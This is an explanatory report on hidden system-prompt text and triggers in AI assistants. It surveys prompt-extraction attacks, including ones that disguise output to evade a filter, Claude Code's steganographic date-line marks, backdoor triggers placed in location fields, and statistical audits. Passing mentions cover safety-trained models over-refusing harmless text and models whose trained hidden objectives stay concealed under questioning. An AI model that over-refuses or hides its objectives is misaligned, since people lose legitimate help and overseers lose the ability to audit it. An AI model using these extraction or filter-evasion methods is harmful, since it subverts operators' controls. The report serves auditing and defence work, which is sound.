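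Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data. The leaked code had dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. It also had an undocumented "Undercover Mode", which exists only in the versions Anthropic's staff use. finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* describes how this mode changes the system prompt and removes the line that credits Claude as co-author of a piece of code.

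A leak shows only the text at the time of the leaked version. Three version numbers later, Claude Code began hiding information about some users in its system prompt, so the leaked files could not have revealed this.

### How well extraction works

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so it can repeat any part of either, and only its training makes it less likely to repeat the hidden part. An attacker might ask for the hidden text directly, ask for a translation of it, or work up to the request over several messages.

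Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried this on eleven models with prompts they already knew, so they could check the results. They wrote five simple requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running the attack on one prompt cost less than a dollar. They counted a guess as approximately correct if

LCS(prompt, guess) / length of prompt ≥ 0.9

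LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. By this measure they recovered 86% of prompts from GPT-4, 95% from the largest Llama 2 model and 68% from Alpaca, a small early model. When they required every sentence to match exactly, the figure for GPT-4 fell to 63%.

The missing tenth could include the trigger. A guess at a 4,000-token prompt could omit 400 tokens and still count as a success, and a line like the goblin rule in Codex takes up only a few dozen tokens.

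Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It completely stopped the basic attack on the three models they tried. They then asked the models to disguise their output to evade the filter. Alpaca was too weak to follow such requests, but the largest Llama 2 model, which was more capable, still revealed about 72% of its prompts.

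Later studies have used very different tests of success:

- *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to recover exact prompts from five models, including Llama 3.
- Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store.
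- Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, ordered each model to protect it, and had an AI agent guided by a researcher try to get it out.
- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, let a coding agent choose among 28 strategies and learn which ones worked on each model.
- Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, wrote or collected 150 prompts, from short role descriptions to commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens.

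| Target | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2025 | The exact prompt | About 99% of short prompts and 92% of long ones |
| 1,200 public applications, 2026 | Text that the developer or two reviewers accepted as genuine | 89% of applications |
| 363 models, 2026 | The exact code, at least once | 82% of models |
| 41 models, 2026 | Similar descriptions across repeated attempts | 100% of models, but only Grok's prompt word for word |
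| GPT-4o with 150 prompts, 2026 | Share of the prompt's key terms in the recovered text | 31% on average for the best attack |

The result for the 16-character code is the easiest to interpret, because a model can't guess a random code. But it shows only that a model output one short string at least once, which is much easier than reproducing a long prompt without mistakes.

The 100% result is much weaker than it seems, because in 68% of cases Zheng and colleagues recovered only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. A model could give such a description from its training alone, even without a system prompt.

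Li and colleagues found that an older attack did worse as prompts became longer and more structured, and when the software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed the user only the final answer. Many current assistants work this way, so the high rates for short prompts are a poor guide to how much of a modern assistant's prompt an outsider can recover.

They also showed that scores based on shared words can mislead. In their example, the real prompt instructed an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One supposed copy, which instructed the agent to refuse all three tasks, scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of overlap because most of the words were the same. Another copy described the task correctly in different words and scored 27.

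### Instructions to keep the prompt secret

Many developers add a line forbidding the model to reveal its prompt. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had such a line. These lines therefore often fail, but how much they help is unclear because the researchers don't report what share of the applications that kept their prompts secret also had one.

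Zheng and colleagues ran a better test. They put known prompts into four leading models and measured how similar the extracted text was to the original, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The average score was 0.72 with no defence, 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.59 with a long description of known attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62.

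Yang and colleagues examined why these defensive instructions fail and found that, during the first part of an answer, the model's attention heads put less and less weight on them and more on the attacker's request. To draw attention back to the instructions, the researchers added a soft prompt, a set of trained numbers that the model processes in place of ordinary tokens.

Other defences replace the whole system prompt with such numbers. They resist extraction better but make applications less useful. They would also make hidden instructions harder to inspect, because even a complete copy of the numbers would contain no readable text.

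### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Since a model may invent a prompt, people use three checks on an extracted text.

The simplest way to check an extracted prompt is to repeat the extraction in fresh sessions, because within a single conversation the model can copy its earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to judge how well different extractions of the same prompt agreed. Extractions it rated at least 90% likely to be correct were correct more than 90% of the time for most target models, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca. Yang and colleagues required similar text in at least seven of ten attempts before two researchers independently reviewed a case. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation instead.

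Repeating an extraction attempt exposes random inventions, but a model can also repeat a mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one. The researchers attribute this to training on text from other companies' models. In their controlled tests, agreement between attempts correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94), but they acknowledge that when a model's prompt is unknown, they can measure only agreement, not accuracy.

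A second check is whether different people get the same text. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they use separate accounts and word their requests differently, and if nobody has yet published the text. Once a copy is online, an assistant with web search may find it and present it as its own prompt. Matching answers to one person's repeated leading question, as in the case of Claude's ethics reminder, are weaker evidence.

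The best check on an extracted prompt is a copy the company has published. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt by asking for it in other languages and translating the answers back. The result closely matched a version an Anthropic employee had posted, but it lacked three sentences and had one new one. The same differences appeared in several languages, so the researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

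Dated copies make such differences easier to explain. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) describes turning Anthropic's archive into a history of what changed and when, but notes that the archive leaves out Claude Code.

Zheng and colleagues compared several of their extractions with known texts. They used cosine similarity, for which software converts each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. If the lists are a and b, the score is

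(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Their extraction from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published. One from a helper agent in Claude Code scored 0.94 against text that other developers had recovered from the program itself. For two coding tools with public prompts, the scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

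A score of 0.94 does not mean that 94% of the instructions are correct. Li and colleagues' reversed calendar prompt scored 97 out of 100 on a measure that also compares meanings numerically, and the accurate paraphrase scored 87. Anyone checking for a particular instruction has to compare the actual lines.

### Grok 4 Heavy

In July 2025, a few days after Grok's antisemitic replies, an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt. Grok 4 Heavy was xAI's most expensive version of Grok, available only on a $300-a-month plan. According to Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the model spent 98 seconds working and then replied that it was unable to show the prompt. When the user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, the model answered "Yes."

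Other attempts produced the beginning of a prompt before the text stopped. This looked like a reversal of policy, because Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written earlier that year, in a post he later deleted, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason".

Willison soon added two other explanations. The prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website could not display, so a display bug may have hidden the text. Another user had made a prompt appear by asking for the tags in a different form. But Grok 4 Heavy could search the web, so it might have returned the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which was already public. Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

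The "Yes" adds little evidence because the user's question already contained the explanation. A refusal can come from an instruction, the model's training, a separate filter or a display fault, and all four can look the same to the user.

### Reading software on the user's machine

Many assistants run partly on the user's computer. The local program, or client, builds part of the context from information such as the date and the project's files, then sends it to the company. Users can examine this part of the context without asking the model anything, by reading the client's code or recording the requests it sends.

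The code is often hard to read because companies commonly minify it, shortening names and removing spaces. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, showed how a developer could still study Claude Code by reformatting its main file. Zechner also had to disable a check that closed the program when someone tried to watch it run with a debugger, a tool for following code step by step.

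Developers now publish prompts recovered from successive versions of Claude Code. Recovering a prompt from the software, unlike extracting it from the model, does not depend on whether the model will or can repeat it.

### The marks in Claude Code's date line

Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In late June 2026, two developers found that, under some conditions, the program changed the punctuation in that sentence to record information about the user's connection. An extraction would probably have missed this change.

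According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the code first and traced it back to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Thereallo, a developer who was inspecting version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons, published the relevant code on 30 June. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo called the technique prompt steganography; steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. AgentPedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* adds that the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in three versions.

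#### What set the marks

The code ran its checks only if the user had changed ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the setting that determines where Claude Code sends its requests. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the date line stayed normal, even for a user in Shanghai.

Otherwise the program checked three things:

- whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi
- whether the address belonged to one of about 147 listed domains, mostly those of Chinese companies, AI developers and services that resell or redirect access to models
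- whether the address contained one of 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot"

The time zone determined the date separator. A match changed 2026-06-30 to 2026/06/30. The other two checks determined the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Domain match | Keyword match | Character | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' | U+0027 |
| Yes | No | ’ | U+2019 |
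| No | Yes | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ | U+02B9 |

The Unicode standard gives every character its own number, so software can immediately tell these four characters apart, even though they look almost the same in many fonts.

With two separators and four apostrophes, the line had

2 × 4 = 8 = 2³

possible states, so it could carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and here each bit corresponded to one of the three checks.

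Suppose a developer in Shanghai used a gateway, a server that forwards requests, at the invented address deepseek-test.example.com. The keyword and the time zone would match, but the domain would not. Claude Code would then write "Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30.", with slashes and the third apostrophe.

The checks were crude. The domain list included "cn", and the code matched any address that ended with a listed domain, so every address ending in .cn would match. The unmarked state was also ambiguous because it covered both people who connected directly to Anthropic and people whose gateways matched nothing.

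Anthropic had disguised the lists with XOR, an operation that combines each character's number with a fixed key, here 91. The letter "d" has the number 100, and 100 XOR 91 is 63, the number for a question mark. Applying the same key again turns 63 back into 100. XOR hides the company names from a simple text search, but someone who reads the code can recover them.

#### Anthropic's explanation and the removal

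Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marks "an experiment we launched in March". He said Anthropic had meant them to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. The team had since added stronger protections, he said, and had been meaning to remove the code. (March is slightly earlier than the 2 April release in which LegitMichel777 first found it.)

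The explanation fits the lists, and Anthropic did have a problem with resellers. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that unauthorised sellers offered $100-a-month subscriptions for as little as $12. Marking the prompt also had a practical advantage, because a gateway may replace a user's credentials and other technical details but normally has to pass on the prompt for Claude to work.

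Thereallo thought the purpose made sense but the method was poor, since anyone trying to evade detection could change the address or the time zone. The people most likely to be marked were "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic's documentation recommends the address setting to companies that route requests through a gateway for security or cost control. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field, which those companies could have inspected or blocked.

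Anthropic released version 2.1.197 on 1 July to remove the code. Neither its public release notes nor those for 2.1.91, the version that added the code, mentioned the change. On 3 July, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks".

"Backdoor" can mean a hidden way into a computer system or a secret trigger trained into a model. Penligent found no evidence that the marks gave anyone access to a user's machine, files or passwords. There is also no evidence of a trained trigger. The marks carried information to Anthropic, and no source shows that they changed Claude's answers.

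It is not certain how Anthropic used the marks. The design strongly suggests that its servers read them, but the company has not published the server code, said how long it kept the information or explained what happened after a match. The model also received the altered punctuation, but I have found no report of anyone comparing its answers with and without the marks.

Someone who had extracted Claude Code's prompt could easily have missed all this. The model or a text editor might have replaced the unusual apostrophe with an ordinary one, and even a perfect copy would have looked normal to most readers. The code had been on users' computers for about three months before anyone published it.

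### What stays out of view

Inspecting the client shows what leaves the user's machine, but not what happens next. If the company adds text on its own servers, the user receives only the answer. GPT-5's hidden date line is added this way, and Claude's reminders would be too if the software inserts them as usize suspected. A developer who recorded every request to Claude Fable 5 would have found no trace of a safeguard that changed the prompt on the server or altered the model's internal activity.

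Extraction can reveal some server-side text because the model reads it, but not a line that a classifier inserts only in other conversations. Trying to extract text may also trigger a different safeguard, so the person sees text that ordinary users never receive.

As with any trained trigger, knowing the exact wording of hidden text may not reveal its effect on the model. For example, the code for the date marks is public, so anyone can work out what each apostrophe meant in the client software. But a developer could train a model to give weaker answers whenever the prompt contained the third apostrophe, without changing the client's code. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

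### Why security specialists advise against secrets in prompts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Serpa and colleagues quote its warning that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". OWASP also advised developers not to use the system prompt as a security control.

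The 2026 edition, which DeepStrike (2026) dates to August, renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti, a security company, lists it eighth and says it now covers any hidden operational context. According to SecureFlag, a security training company, this includes tool descriptions, documents the software retrieves and other rules it adds. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of it. Under the entry, exposure is a security problem when the text contains passwords or other information that helps an attacker, such as a safeguard's rules.

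Some developers still put secrets in system prompts. Yang and colleagues found credentials or similar access details in about 17 (1.6%) of the leaking applications. A popular travel planner's system prompt contained the key to a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

The usual remedy is to keep the secret in software that the model cannot read. For example, if the garden shop gives its staff a discount code, the assistant can pass any code a customer types to the checkout system, which returns only "valid" or "not valid". The model isn't given the staff code, so it cannot reveal it, however someone phrases the request.

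## Testing an assistant's behaviour from outside

An outsider who cannot obtain the hidden text can still send requests and study the answers. If a trigger changes what the assistant does, the change should show up in a large enough set of answers, whether it comes from a written instruction, a trained trigger or a steering vector. The outsider can seldom tell from the answers alone which of these the company used.

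### The paired test

A paired test compares answers to two sets of requests that differ only in the suspected trigger. Suppose a customer of the invented garden shop suspects that the word "kill" makes the assistant withhold doses. The customer could proceed like this:

1. Choose the condition and the outcome before seeing any answers. Here the condition is the word "kill", and the outcome is whether the answer states how much of the product to use.
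2. Write pairs of requests that otherwise match, such as "What can I use to kill slugs?" and "What can I use to get rid of slugs?" The pairs should cover many pests, because a hundred repeats of one question reveal little about other questions.
3. Send the requests in random order, each in a new conversation, so that a software update or a busy afternoon affects both sets about equally. If several accounts take part, each should send both versions.
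4. Separate the answers from the requests, and remove any wording that shows which request an answer belongs to.
5. Have someone grade the answers without knowing which set they came from.
6. Compare the rates.

Suppose there are 300 pairs, and the assistant gives a dose in 240 of the "get rid of" answers (80%) and in 210 of the "kill" answers (70%). If the word made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

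The tester can get more out of the same answers by looking at the pairs that disagree. If b is the number of pairs in which only the "get rid of" answer has a dose, and c the number in which only the "kill" answer has one, McNemar's test uses

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With b = 45 and c = 15, the result is 15. Comparing the two rates while ignoring the pairs gives only 8 on the same scale.

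Prompts are harder to match when the suspected trigger is a whole subject. A researcher who suspected a safeguard like the one in Fable 5 could ask for help with training a language model and with training a weather model, but one task may be harder than the other. To allow for this, the researcher can send the same pairs of prompts to a second assistant. If the success rate on the language-model tasks is lower by 20 percentage points on the first assistant and by 10 on the second, difficulty may explain 10 of the 20 points, leaving 10 unexplained. The comparison works only if the second assistant has no similar trigger.

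### How many requests a test needs

For two groups of separate requests with success rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

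| Success without the trigger | Success with it | Requests in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | about 23 |
| 80% | 50% | about 39 |
| 80% | 70% | about 293 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% | 79% | about 25,600 |

Halving the difference in answer quality roughly quadruples the number of answers a tester needs to detect it. Large effects are therefore easy to find, but a company can weaken answers so slightly that most testers lack the resources to detect the change.

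Rare triggers are harder still. If a trigger fires at random on a share f of requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − f)

With f = 0.0003, the share of traffic Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, n is 9,985. The tester would then have about three affected answers, unmarked, among nearly ten thousand. Comparing success rates would not help much. Even if the trigger made every affected answer fail, the overall rate would fall only from 80% to 79.976%, and detecting that drop would take about 44 million requests in each group.

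But classifiers do not flag requests at random. Suppose one flags half the requests on a certain subject, and flagging cuts a request's success rate from 80% to 40%. A tester who guesses the subject will see success fall from 80% to 60%, and needs only about 82 requests in each group to detect the drop.

A secret phrase offers no such shortcut. If it has three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

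100,000³ = 10¹⁵

possibilities. At a thousand guesses a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years.

### Testing suspected words in DeepSeek

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a targeted test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the end of the system prompt by adding details irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". It tried 121 versions of the prompt and sent each task five times with each version, which produced 250 answers per version.

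Another language model graded the code for security flaws. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and against those grades the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. DeepSeek wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet.

That single comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 answers on each side, its p-value is about 0.03, and about six of 120 such comparisons would reach the 5% level by chance. Five answers to the same task also contain less information than answers to five different tasks. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, which strengthens the case. The refusals are also clearer evidence, since DeepSeek refused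 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or API, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

The company doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Ordinary safety training can have similar side effects. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. One training method made a model refuse about 70% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including advice on ignoring spaces when comparing two versions of a file. A paired test would detect this effect, but the result would not show that somebody had planted a trigger.

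A tester can also miss a trigger by testing under the wrong conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious assistant. The trained model also gave harmful answers under other, milder prompts. It did so especially often when the prompt had a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, almost the same wording that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. The original GPT-4.1 did not give such answers under these prompts.

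### Comparing whole sets of answers

A tester with no particular word in mind can instead check whether a service produces the same range of text as a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each source.

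To compare two continuations of the same prompt, software counts the positions at which they have the same token. If P is the trusted copy and Q the service, the distance between them is

average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Suppose two continuations from P match at 12 positions on average, two from Q match at 14, and one from P and one from Q match at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the software shuffles the continuations between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the test reports a difference between P and Q.

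In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which means storing the weights with less precision to save money. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the Wikipedia continuations alone. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 of them. Some differed from Meta's published weights by as much as an entirely different model would. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed, and the paper discloses this.)

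The method works poorly when only some answers change, as is usual with inserted text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from a quantized version of it. When 20% came from the quantized version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would falsely flag the original model alone. Classifiers trained to recognise each version's style scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

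*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better on such mixtures by examining each answer separately. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer is to that copy:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the copy's predicted probabilities at that point. The software first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers with z above 3.

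The tests used 200 requests, with a different model answering 10% of them. In 13 of 16 set-ups, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and it raised false alarms on services that made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution.

The initial adjustment makes the method less useful for finding hidden prompts. *API-TAIL* treats a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate choice and tries not to flag it, so a service could pass even if it added a biased instruction to every conversation. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used on Claude or most of OpenAI's models.

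Changing ordinary settings can also make an assistant look as if it is running a different model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit for detecting substituted models flagged an actual change of model 78% of the time and a change between minimal and high reasoning effort 61% of the time. It flagged a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, only 8% of the time.

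### Detecting a changed system prompt

In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin and colleagues designed a test specifically for system prompts, to help companies find out whether somebody had copied theirs. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett adapted the test to look for political or religious steering.

The tester asks the same general questions several times before and after a suspected change. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each period, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the periods. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

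In the experiments, some biased prompts gave the model a religious identity. Others told it to believe a conspiracy theory and let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. For Grok 4, the researchers added a conservative Christian slant to the long prompt that xAI had published.

| Bias | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
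| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most relevant to hidden triggers because the questions were about politics in general, with no mention of the theory. The Grok result is narrower than it appears because all the trials used the same altered prompt.

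Kröger and Barkett warn that the test is very sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt could produce a detectable shift, so a positive result does not show that the assistant's opinions have changed. The test also needs answers from before the change, so it cannot detect a bias that has been in the prompt since launch.

### Watching a service over time

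Collecting those earlier answers is cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they asked for one token of output and the probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. About 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace provide these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service this way for a year would cost 14 cents.

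They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier ones, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new system prompt from a new model or new hardware.

Most services return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If d is the difference between the two tokens' scores inside the model and T is the temperature, the probability of the first token is

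1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, d is 0 and each appears half the time. If a tiny change to the model raises d to 0.01, the favoured token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises to only 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. The researchers found suitable prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that produced different answers.

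They then checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these. On 29 January the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

This kind of monitoring could reveal a new standing instruction, because any change to the context can alter the probabilities of the first token. It would miss the garden shop's line about poisons, because the software never inserts that line when the message is "x".

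### Token counts and response times

Many APIs report how many input tokens they processed. Suppose a one-letter message has always counted as 9 tokens, including the special tokens around it, and one day counts as 1,209. The company has probably added about 1,200 tokens of text. Token counts vary much less than answers, so a few requests may be enough to detect the change. A tester can also check whether a suspect message causes text to be inserted by subtracting the message's own tokens from the reported count and comparing the result with that for a harmless message.

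Chauvin and colleagues used a similar check when choosing services for their 2026 study, excluding any that reported more than 10 input tokens for a single letter. A high count shows that text was added but not what it says, and it may be a harmless list of tools. Companies can also leave their own additions out of the count they report, so a normal count is only weak evidence that nothing was added. For example, Anthropic does not charge for Claude's hidden self-assessments, so they need not appear on a customer's bill.

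Response times are weaker evidence. A classifier, a longer prompt or a different model can each delay the first token, but so can other customers' requests. If response times typically vary by 200 milliseconds (one standard deviation) and the suspected delay is 20, the number of requests needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200 / 20)² ≈ 1,570

Even a reliable delay has many possible causes. When Cai and colleagues switched on a security feature of their hardware, the time to the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with the same model and prompt. Cached text can also make a repeated request faster, which is another reason to randomise the order of requests.

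In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew the same distinction when they audited unofficial resellers of well-known models. They treated differences in speed as a sign that a service did not behave like the official one, but called the evidence consistent with substitution only if the service matched a specific other model. Of 24 services, 11 failed the identity check. On a set of medical questions, the resellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the official version.

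### Other explanations for a difference

An assistant may answer the same request in different ways, most commonly because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random choice, but answers can still vary because servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter the calculations. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with random choice switched off, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

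Companies also change their products without notice, sometimes by mistake. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the cause. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A user who received these worse answers might reasonably have suspected a silent safeguard. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Sending both sets of requests over the same hours, rather than comparing this week's answers with last month's, protects against mistaking such changes for a safeguard.

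Accounts can also differ in their memories, custom instructions, subscription plan and country. Testing can change how a product treats an account, as usize found when Claude's app began sending every test to an older model. A company could recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the proper model, so new questions make a more reliable test.

Asking an assistant to explain its behaviour is not a conclusive test. Cai and colleagues asked several models about their own technical details, such as size, and fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Adding the line "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" to the system prompt made other companies' models much less likely to identify themselves correctly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into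 a model. Under realistic conditions, questioning the model directly never revealed the objective.

### What a user can do in an hour

Ordinary users have fewer options than researchers. They usually see only a fixed interface, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out, and cannot control the sampling or inspect the company's logs. But they can run a small paired test.

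A user can test about twenty pairs of short requests in an hour if the answers are easy to grade. The user should switch off memory and custom instructions, start a new chat for each request and toss a coin to decide which request in each pair to send first. A friend can then grade the answers without seeing the requests.

Only the pairs with different grades count. If the suspected word has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to differ in either direction. If there are six such pairs, the probability that they all differ in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five, it is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

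A customer of the garden shop who got six such pairs could conclude that the assistant was probably withholding doses more often when the request contained "kill", at least in that account on that day. The customer could not tell whether the cause was an inserted line, the model's training or the ordinary meaning of the word, which might make any assistant more careful. Repeating the test from another account would show whether the effect is specific to the first, and trying it on another company's assistant would help show whether it is specific to the shop's assistant or common to many models.

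If all twenty pairs received matching grades, the word could still be changing the grade in up to about 14% of such pairs, because at that rate about one in twenty tests of this size would find no mismatch. The customer would also learn nothing about the words they did not try.

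## Audits with access to the model's weights, training data or logs

Customers can only send messages and study the answers. An auditor who works with the company, or who downloads an openly available model, can often examine more. The table lists five kinds of access.

| Access | What it adds | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw API | Requests without the chat product's prompt, memories and tools, in large numbers and with fixed settings | Text or model changes that the company's servers add |
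| Control of the system prompt | Tests of triggers that users cannot write, such as a location line | Text above that prompt, and conditions nobody thinks to try |
| Weights | Tests without the company's software, and a view of the model's internal activity | Text added while the service runs, and well-hidden trained triggers |
| Training data | A search for the examples that taught the trigger | Examples that look harmless |
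| Production logs of complete contexts | The text the model read in real conversations | Conditions that no request has met yet, and what a trained trigger does |

An auditor can have one of these without the others. Downloading a model, for instance, provides its weights but usually not its training data.

Auditors benefit from controlling the system prompt because software often fills in parts of it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes test models whose system prompt includes the user's location and internet address. In one version, the trigger is the city Reykjavik in the location line, which makes the model write "Magic location detected!" and carry out an attacker's task. Users in other cities cannot edit that line, but an auditor who writes the system prompt can try a long list of cities.

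Another version reacts to any address in a block of 65,536. All addresses of this type fit into 65,536 such blocks. An auditor would first have to suspect that the address mattered, but could then find the trigger with one request per block, if the model reacts every time.

### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

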